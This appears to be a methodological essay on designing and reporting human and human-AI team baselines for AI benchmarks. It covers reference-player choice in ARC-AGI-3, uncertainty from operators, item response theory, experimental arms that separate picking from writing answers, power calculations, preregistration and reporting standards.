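ARC Prize first used the second-best player's action count on each level as the human reference. It later switched to the upper median, which is third place if four or five people complete the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as the main reason for the switch. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could put the lowest action count out of reach, however well the person played afterwards.

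The choice of reference person can change a score a lot under this rule, which divides the human's action count by the model's and squares the result. For example, a model that needs 30 actions on a level would score 11% against a second-best person who needed 10 and 25% against a median person who needed 15. But ARC Prize found that switching to the median person, together with a higher cap on each level's score, raised scores by only about half a point.

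*ARC-AGI-3* also tracks a "best first-run playthrough", which combines the fewest actions anyone took on each level, even if a different person set each record. Like a union, it is equivalent to having an oracle pick the best player for each level, so any single player may not have done as well.

The median leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, and 2 of 14 finished another. The reference is therefore the median successful player, who is better than the median player wherever many people fail.

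ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. That median covers only people who completed the level, so the comparison understates the model's lead over everyone who tried.

### Uncertainty from the operators

A benchmark score is uncertain because different items might have given a different result. A human baseline has a second source of uncertainty, because different people might have too. If operators' true scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the average from this source is *s*/√*m* for *m* operators. With a standard deviation of 10 points:

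| Operators | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8 points | ±25 points |
| 9 | 3.3 points | ±7.7 points |
| 25 | 2.0 points | ±4.1 points |

The margins for small pools are wide partly because researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from the same few people. Adding items doesn't reduce the standard error from the choice of operators, which would still be 5.8 points if three operators answered a million items each.

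SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning with more than 200 multiple-choice questions, including trick questions. Its human baseline is 83.7%, from nine participants, and the best model on its page, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%. If the participants' abilities had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error from the choice of people alone would be almost twice the humans' 1.8-point lead, so another nine people could easily have scored below the model.

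Researchers can badly underestimate this uncertainty by treating every answer as independent. Nine operators who answer 200 items each give 1,800 answers. If 66% are right, the usual formula for a percentage gives a standard error of 1.1 points. But the choice of operators contributes 3.3 points and the choice of items up to about 3.3 more, for a combined standard error of up to 4.7. Comparing the operators with a model on the same items can cancel some of the item uncertainty, because hard items tend to lower both scores, but the uncertainty from the choice of operators remains.

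A claim about how well people do with a model also covers operators who were not in the study, so its margin of error has to include both sources of uncertainty. Neither source matters if the goal is only to show that the items are solvable.

### Separating skill from difficulty

Operators often answer different items, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates people's skill and the items' difficulty together. In the simple version that *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) describes, a person with skill *s* answers an item of difficulty *d* correctly with probability

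1/(1 + *e*^−(*s* − *d*)).

Someone whose skill equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One unit more skill raises this to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%.

A model with crossed operator and item effects can be used when each operator answers many items and many operators answer each item. It treats the operators as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much people in that population differ, which gives a margin of error for new operators as well as new items. Researchers can add a term for the experimental condition and let its size vary between people to see whether some benefit from the AI more than others. They can also fit the model separately to covered and uncovered items to estimate how much operators differ in picking answers and in adding them.

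Three operators are too few to estimate how much people differ, even with a sophisticated model. A model can correct for one person having drawn harder items than another, but not fully for people skipping the items they expect to fail, as ARC-AGI-2's testers had reason to do. Giving each person a single skill number may also be too crude, because it assumes that everyone finds the same items hard. *Do great minds think alike?* makes this objection when comparing people with AI systems.

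Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimate separate abilities for each person working alone (θ) and working with an AI (κ). They analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning tasks with and without help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. The method controls for task difficulty, so a person's κ shouldn't be high just because they had easier tasks when the AI was available.

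A model with separate abilities for working alone (θ) and working with the AI (κ) fitted the results better than a model with one ability, in which solo skill also predicts how well people do with the AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that the two-ability model improved the expected log predictive density, a measure of predictive accuracy, by 50.9 with a standard error of 10.2. This difference of about five standard errors is strong evidence that κ and θ are different abilities.

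Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. The least able people gained the most, though the most able still performed best when working with an AI. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they are measured against people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues would call them human augmentation, and they don't show that the teams beat GPT-4o working alone.

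People who were better at inferring what others know and think, an ability called theory of mind, did better when working with the AI but not when working alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* adds that access to AI brought no benefit when theory of mind was zero. The estimated effect was −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, which is too wide to rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

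κ doesn't separate picking from adding. Someone might have a high κ because of good prompts, a sharp eye for wrong answers, or knowledge that fills gaps in the model's. The link with theory of mind hints that communication matters, and Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's replies varied with how well people took its perspective from moment to moment. In a pick-only condition with frozen candidates, good prompting couldn't help, so a κ estimated there would be closer to a measure of picking.

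A benchmark study that chooses operators by their solo scores may select people who perform well alone but are only average when working with a model.

### Who the operators are

Expertise matters more on some benchmarks than others. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require no special knowledge, and Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's performance on them and their occupation, programming experience or self-reported mathematical ability. On FrontierMath, a team without a topologist had little chance of solving the advanced topology problems.

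The evidence on experts who work with AI is less clear. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a version of the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the type of participant made no significant difference to whether a team beat its stronger member. Teams did best on this comparison when the stronger member was the human, so experts may matter mostly because they are more likely to outperform the model. The experiments also varied greatly in other ways, which could hide an effect of expertise.

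Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee experience with the model, since an excellent chemist may never have used a coding agent. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* argues that researchers have paid too little attention to what people learn from working with AI. ARC-AGI-3 allows no practice because it measures how people handle something new. But a team baseline usually represents people who already know their tools, so operators should get unscored practice items, and researchers should report each operator's experience with the model.

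Operators also keep learning during the study. If everyone answers the items in the same order, the later ones will look easier than they are. Giving each person a different random order prevents this, and recording the order lets researchers estimate how quickly people improve.

Reporting the best operator after the data are in can cause the largest distortion. If true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of nine people will be about 15 points above average, and the best of 25 about 20. Those people really are better, but a larger pool produces a higher top score even when the population is the same.

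The best operator's score is also partly luck. Suppose nine operators are equally able and each has a 66% chance of answering each of 50 items correctly. The highest score among them will be about 76% on average, which overstates that person's ability by about 10 points. To avoid this, researchers can pick the best operator on half of the items and report that person's score on the other half, where the expected score is 66%.

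Removing people can bias the average in the same way. The ARC-AGI-3 researchers excluded a small group who rushed through the games with little effort, apparently because they had misunderstood the payment scheme. This was sensible, but low effort and low ability can look alike in the data, and dropping weak operators raises the baseline. Researchers should set the exclusion rule before they see any scores, base it on behaviour such as time spent, and report the average with and without the excluded people.

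## An experiment that separates the effects

Running all of these conditions on the same items shows how much the score rises each time the operators gain a freedom. Suppose researchers do this for case A of the invented benchmark, where four frozen candidates cover 70% of the 200 items:

| Arm | Score | Step | What the step estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model answer | 50% | | |
| Automatic picker, four candidates | 58% | +8 | Extra attempts, chosen by software |
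| Pick-only | 62% | +4 | People choosing better than the software |
| Own answers allowed | 66% | +4 | Added answers minus lost picks |
| Free collaboration | 71% | +5 | Talking to the model |
| Human alone | 35% | | |

The team scores 21 points more than the model's first answer, but software accounts for 8 of those points by choosing among four attempts. The next 4 points are the operators' lead over that particular software. If a better automatic picker scored 61%, that lead would shrink to 1 point. Researchers should therefore use the best automatic picker they can find, and select it on other items to avoid tuning it to these. The last 5 points may include the benefit of extra attempts, which a sham operator can measure.

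The human-alone arm shows whether the team beats its human member, though it isn't a step in the table. In case A, the team clearly does. If the operators were experts who scored 75% alone, a team score of 71% would be worse than theirs, even though every step in the table would be the same.

In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) describe a similar trap in systems where one language model reads another's answer and writes the final one. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics, accuracy was 33.2 points higher than Llama's own, but Qwen3-8B alone scored another 6.4 points higher. Across 48 pairs of models, with each model taking a turn as reviewer, only 9 of 96 combinations beat the stronger model alone. Reviewers often missed questions they could solve alone. When the other model got such a question wrong, the final answer was right 40% of the time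 if the reviewer was the stronger model and 17% if it was the weaker one.

A simple selector that chose between the two models' separate answers was 2.7 to 4.2 points more accurate than review. The selector had two answers to work with and the reviewer saw only one, so the comparison doesn't exactly match the step from pick-only to own answers. But it is another case where more freedom led to a lower score, which is a good reason to test the two conditions separately.

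### The order of the steps

The number of points each freedom adds depends on the order in which researchers introduce them. In the table, operators could write their own answers before they could talk to the model. Suppose another arm lets operators talk to the model but makes them submit one of its answers, and they score 69%. Talking to the model then adds 7 points instead of 5, and writing adds 2 instead of 4. The total gain from pick-only to free collaboration is 9 points in either order.

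The two freedoms overlap because an operator who knows the answer can either type it or lead the model to it. Researchers who can run the extra arm can report the gains from adding the freedoms in each order, or average them to get 3 points for writing and 6 for prompting the model. Without that arm, researchers can describe the +4 only as the gain from writing when operators can't prompt the model.

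### Who proposes and who picks

In the ladder of arms, all candidate answers come from the model. A two-by-two design also collects candidates from people, then has both people and the model pick from each set. The automatic picker is now the model, acting as a judge. Suppose four people separately answer every item of the invented benchmark, and at least one of them is right on 110 items, or 55%.

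| Candidates from | Coverage | Human picks | Model picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 62% | 58% |
| People | 55% | 44% | 50% |

The bottom row suggests that the model chooses well among answers it didn't write. A researcher who saw only the top row would conclude that the model is worse than people at choosing. Averaged over both rows, the model scores 54% as a picker and people score 53%, so the model's weakness seems to be in detecting its own mistakes. Comparisons within a row are the safest because both pickers have the same candidates, whereas the rows differ in which items they cover and how many candidates are right.

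The items that best separate a model's ability to choose from its ability to solve are those where all four of its own answers were wrong but a person's was right. Suppose there are 15 such items, each with four distinct candidate answers. If the model picks the right one on 12, it can recognise answers that it failed to produce. If it picks the right one on only 4, it does no better than chance, and its success elsewhere probably came from solving the items itself and picking the candidate that matched its answer.

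*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tested the hypothesis that models understand less than people who can produce equally good answers, partly through tasks that required selecting among candidate answers. In newer tests by Li and colleagues, two of three models did better at choosing answers than at writing them. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because it compares models with people and the newer tests had no human participants. The two-by-two design includes people in both the writing and choosing roles.

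Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran something close to three of the four cells. Reviewers rated research ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing their source. Expert-written ideas averaged 4.68 overall. Model-written ideas averaged 4.85 when the model ranked them and 5.34 when a person did. The person and the model agreed on only 17 of their 49 choices. The half-point difference suggests that the person was the better picker, but one researcher did all the picking. The missing cell, in which a model picks among human ideas, would have shown whether the model was poor at judging ideas in general or only its own.

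Pickers shouldn't be able to tell who wrote a candidate. Si and colleagues had a model rewrite every idea in the same style, and expert judges could then identify the AI's ideas only 50% of the time, no better than chance. One of the researchers checked that the rewriting had preserved the content of the human ideas.

The order of options affects models as well as people. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed data in which models chose the first of two texts between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the model and the material. To deal with this, Li and colleagues put the correct option in each of the four positions equally often.

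Testing one model and one group of people can't establish that models in general misjudge their own answers. Żatuchin fits a formula for the share of trials in which picker *j* chooses the text by writer *i*:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *γ*[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a*ᵢ is how appealing the writer's text is to every picker, *b*ⱼ is the picker's general tendency, *γ* applies only when a picker judges its own text, and *e*ᵢⱼ is noise. A two-by-two table has four cells, and the formula has four free quantities besides the noise, so it fits any result perfectly, leaving no data to estimate the noise.

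Żatuchin used data in which five models served in both roles, choosing between model-written and human-written descriptions of products, papers and films. These choices were preferences, with no right answer. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the other effects predicted, which was not significant (*p* = 0.14). An analysis that counted every trial as independent would have found a highly significant effect. Żatuchin estimates that adding models improves a study of this kind more than adding trials. With 200 trials per cell, going from five models to eight would raise the chance of detecting a 5-point effect from 66% to 86%.

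### Assigning items to operators

An operator who has seen an item in one arm can't give a fresh answer in another. Each operator should therefore see an item only once, while every item appears in every arm. Researchers can shuffle the 200 items into four sets and the operators into four groups, then rotate the conditions:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Alone | Pick-only | Own answers | Free |
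| Group B | Pick-only | Own answers | Free | Alone |
| Group C | Own answers | Free | Alone | Pick-only |
| Group D | Free | Alone | Pick-only | Own answers |

If each operator answers five items from each set, 40 operators give each of the 200 items one answer in every condition. At ten minutes per item, each operator works for a little over three hours. Because every operator works in all four conditions, no condition benefits from having abler operators.

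Rotating operators through the conditions lets experience carry over. An operator who has just talked to the model may have learned where it tends to go wrong and pick better afterwards. Researchers should randomise the order in which each operator meets the conditions, and check whether the results hold when they use only each operator's first condition.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) is a simpler example of mixing conditions within each participant. Each clinician judged four randomly chosen patient cases and had AI advice on three of them. The analysis allowed for differences between cases and between clinicians, as the crossed model of operators and items does.

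### How many items the study needs

When two arms use the same items, only the items whose outcome differs between the arms show which arm is better. McNemar's test compares the number of items that only the first arm gets right with the number that only the second gets right. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that the smallest detectable difference therefore depends on how often the outcomes differ as well as on the number of items.

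Let *d* be the share of items that change outcome and *δ* the difference between the two scores. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the number of items is about

*N* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *δ*²))²/*δ*².

If 20% of items change outcome and the difference is 5 points, 12.5% change from wrong to right and 7.5% change from right to wrong. The formula then gives 626 items. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, has a slightly different approximation that gives about 620. Other assumptions change the number a great deal:

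| Comparison | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points, 20% of items change | 626 |
| 5 points, 10% of items change | 312 |
| 4 points, 20% of items change | 979 |
| 5 points, 20% change, strict correction for testing four steps | 890 |
| 5 points, different items in each arm | about 1,400 per arm |

The invented benchmark is therefore too small to detect the steps in its ladder reliably. With 200 items, 20% of them changing outcome, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points, and a real 5-point step would reach significance about 35% of the time. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that power in comparisons between models likewise rises with the number of items, the size of the difference and the rate of agreement. Human arms may agree less often than two similar models, because different people answer the same item.

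These numbers also hold only if the paired differences are independent. Differences from the same operator are correlated, since some people benefit from a condition more than others. A common correction multiplies the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items each operator answers per arm and *ρ* is the correlation that remains after allowing for the operator's general ability. If *ρ* is 0.05, a study with 5 items per operator in each arm needs about 750 items instead of 626, and one with 50 per operator needs about 2,160. Recruiting many operators for a few items each is therefore better than recruiting a few operators for many. The correction is approximate here because each comparison involves two operators, so a simulation based on pilot data would be safer.

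Clustering matters in practice too. Kotawala looked at nine pairs of neighbouring models near the top of the leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions. The benchmark was too small to resolve a difference of the observed size for four of the pairs, and for six after Kotawala allowed for similarity between questions on the same subject.

With 750 items and four human arms, the study needs 3,000 answers. If each operator gives 20 answers and spends ten minutes on each, that requires 150 operators and 500 hours of work. This is feasible for exam questions. Tasks that take four hours each would require 12,000 hours, so researchers would have to drop arms or settle for detecting only large differences.

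### What to preregister

A study with this many arms offers many ways to find a favourable comparison afterwards. Before collecting any answers, the researchers should publish:

- the steps they will test and the correction for testing several;
- the model version, the number of candidates and the rule for merging duplicates;
- the automatic picker, time limits and pay;
- the number of items and operators, and when recruitment stops;
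- the rules for excluding operators and scoring missing answers;
- the result that would lead them to conclude that operators add little.

A step that isn't statistically significant may still be large. The researchers could therefore commit in advance to calling the gain from writing negligible only if its confidence interval lies entirely below 2 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every pairwise comparison, including those the researcher might prefer to leave out.

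Researchers can change their analysis plan if they also report the original analysis. In the sepsis study, the main analysis differed from the preregistered one, but the researchers reported both, with the preregistered analysis in a supplement, and the two led to consistent conclusions.

### Are the restricted arms too artificial?

Few people work with a fixed list of answers and a model that can't reply, so operators' scores in the restricted arms may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Only the free-collaboration arm should serve as an estimate of how well people do with their usual tools, and the restricted arms are there to explain that score.

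Picking among a model's proposals is also a larger part of real work than the objection suggests. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes the development of an AI model of that name, using 769 task records from 56 participants. In 55.4% of decisions about methods or settings, an AI proposed the option and a person selected it. People made the final choice in 85.5% of all decisions about methods or settings, including those where they had proposed the option themselves.

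Besides picking, people helped when a task ran into difficulty, mostly by adding context or clarifying requirements (35.2% of 588 tasks) or by diagnosing the problem or changing the method (34.7%). They edited part of the work in only 3.2% of cases and took over in 0.7%. A pick-only arm would miss most of this help. So would an arm where operators can write answers but can't talk to the model, which is probably the least realistic arm of all. These figures were self-reported by participants in one project, and the options they picked from were research methods, not finished answers.

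Restrictions could also change how hard people try. An operator who can't correct a bad set of candidates may lose interest and click quickly, which would lower the pick-only score and make writing look more valuable than it is. Comparing the time spent on covered items in the two arms would help detect this.

### A version with one arm

Most teams that build a benchmark can afford only one human arm, usually free collaboration. They can still learn a lot from it at little extra cost:

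1. Before the operators start, run the model several times on each item and save the answers.
2. Ask each operator for an answer before showing any model output.
3. Save everything the model writes during the session, including abandoned conversations.
4. Report the coverage of the frozen candidates and of the conversations, along with the pick rate and addition rate for each.

Suppose the free-collaboration operators in case A get 142 items right, of which 124 have a correct frozen candidate. In the saved conversations for the other 18, the model wrote the correct answer first on 11 and the operator wrote it first on 7. The operators had the correct answer on 5 of those 7 before they saw any output. They added between 7 and 18 answers, depending on how much credit they deserve for the 11 that the model wrote first. At least 87% of the team's correct answers were on items that the model could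 already solve in four attempts.

Anyone can also use the saved candidates to test a new automatic picker later, without recruiting more people. But this version can't show how the operators would have scored with fewer freedoms. Asking for a pre-advice answer may also affect the result, which researchers could check by asking for one on only a random half of the items.

### What reporting standards ask for

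Published standards already require some of this information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological evaluations, three of which apply to human baselines. Much of its advice comes from a human-baseline checklist by Wei and colleagues (2025), including its recommendations to choose the number of participants by a power calculation, report comparable statistics and uncertainty for people and models, disclose any differences between the human and AI versions of the test, and give participants enough time, suitable tools and strong incentives. None of the points taken from Wei and colleagues concerns people who work with a model.

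The standard's example of a good baseline rules out such people, since its experts have internet access "excluding AI assistance tools". An appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends reporting which models participants used, whether safeguards were on, and what training and experience participants had with AI. It also warns that participants often use the model less than researchers expect, and that some rely on it so much that they neglect the internet.

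| Information | In *STREAM (ChemBio)*? |
|---|---|
| Number, qualifications and recruitment of participants | Yes |
| Scores with uncertainty | Yes |
| Time, resources and incentives | Yes |
| Models used, AI training and experience | Only in the guidance on uplift studies |
| Answers before seeing model output | No |
| Candidates that participants saw, and their coverage | No |
| Score of an automatic picker on the same candidates | No |

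A baseline could therefore meet all three criteria without anyone being able to separate the human and AI contributions to its score. For example, the 420 participants in the "human baseline" in the study by Xu and colleagues could use AI tools, so readers can't tell how many of the supposedly human answers came from a model.

Developers have not always met even the existing criteria. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reviewed reports on three leading models from spring 2025, before the standard came out. The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. None of the three reports specified which results would have changed its conclusions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer reporting scheme, asks evaluators to pilot the test, calibrate baselines and report their plan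 before they run it.

The standard requires more detail about how models choose answers than about how people do. Even for partial credit, developers must briefly describe how they sampled the model's answers, for example whether they kept the best of several. In the standard's example, a developer generates five responses and submits "the highest-scoring response". If that means the response the graders marked highest, the result is an oracle picker's score, which a user could not achieve. A matching criterion for human baselines would require reporting how many model answers each participant saw and on how many items at least one of those answers was right.
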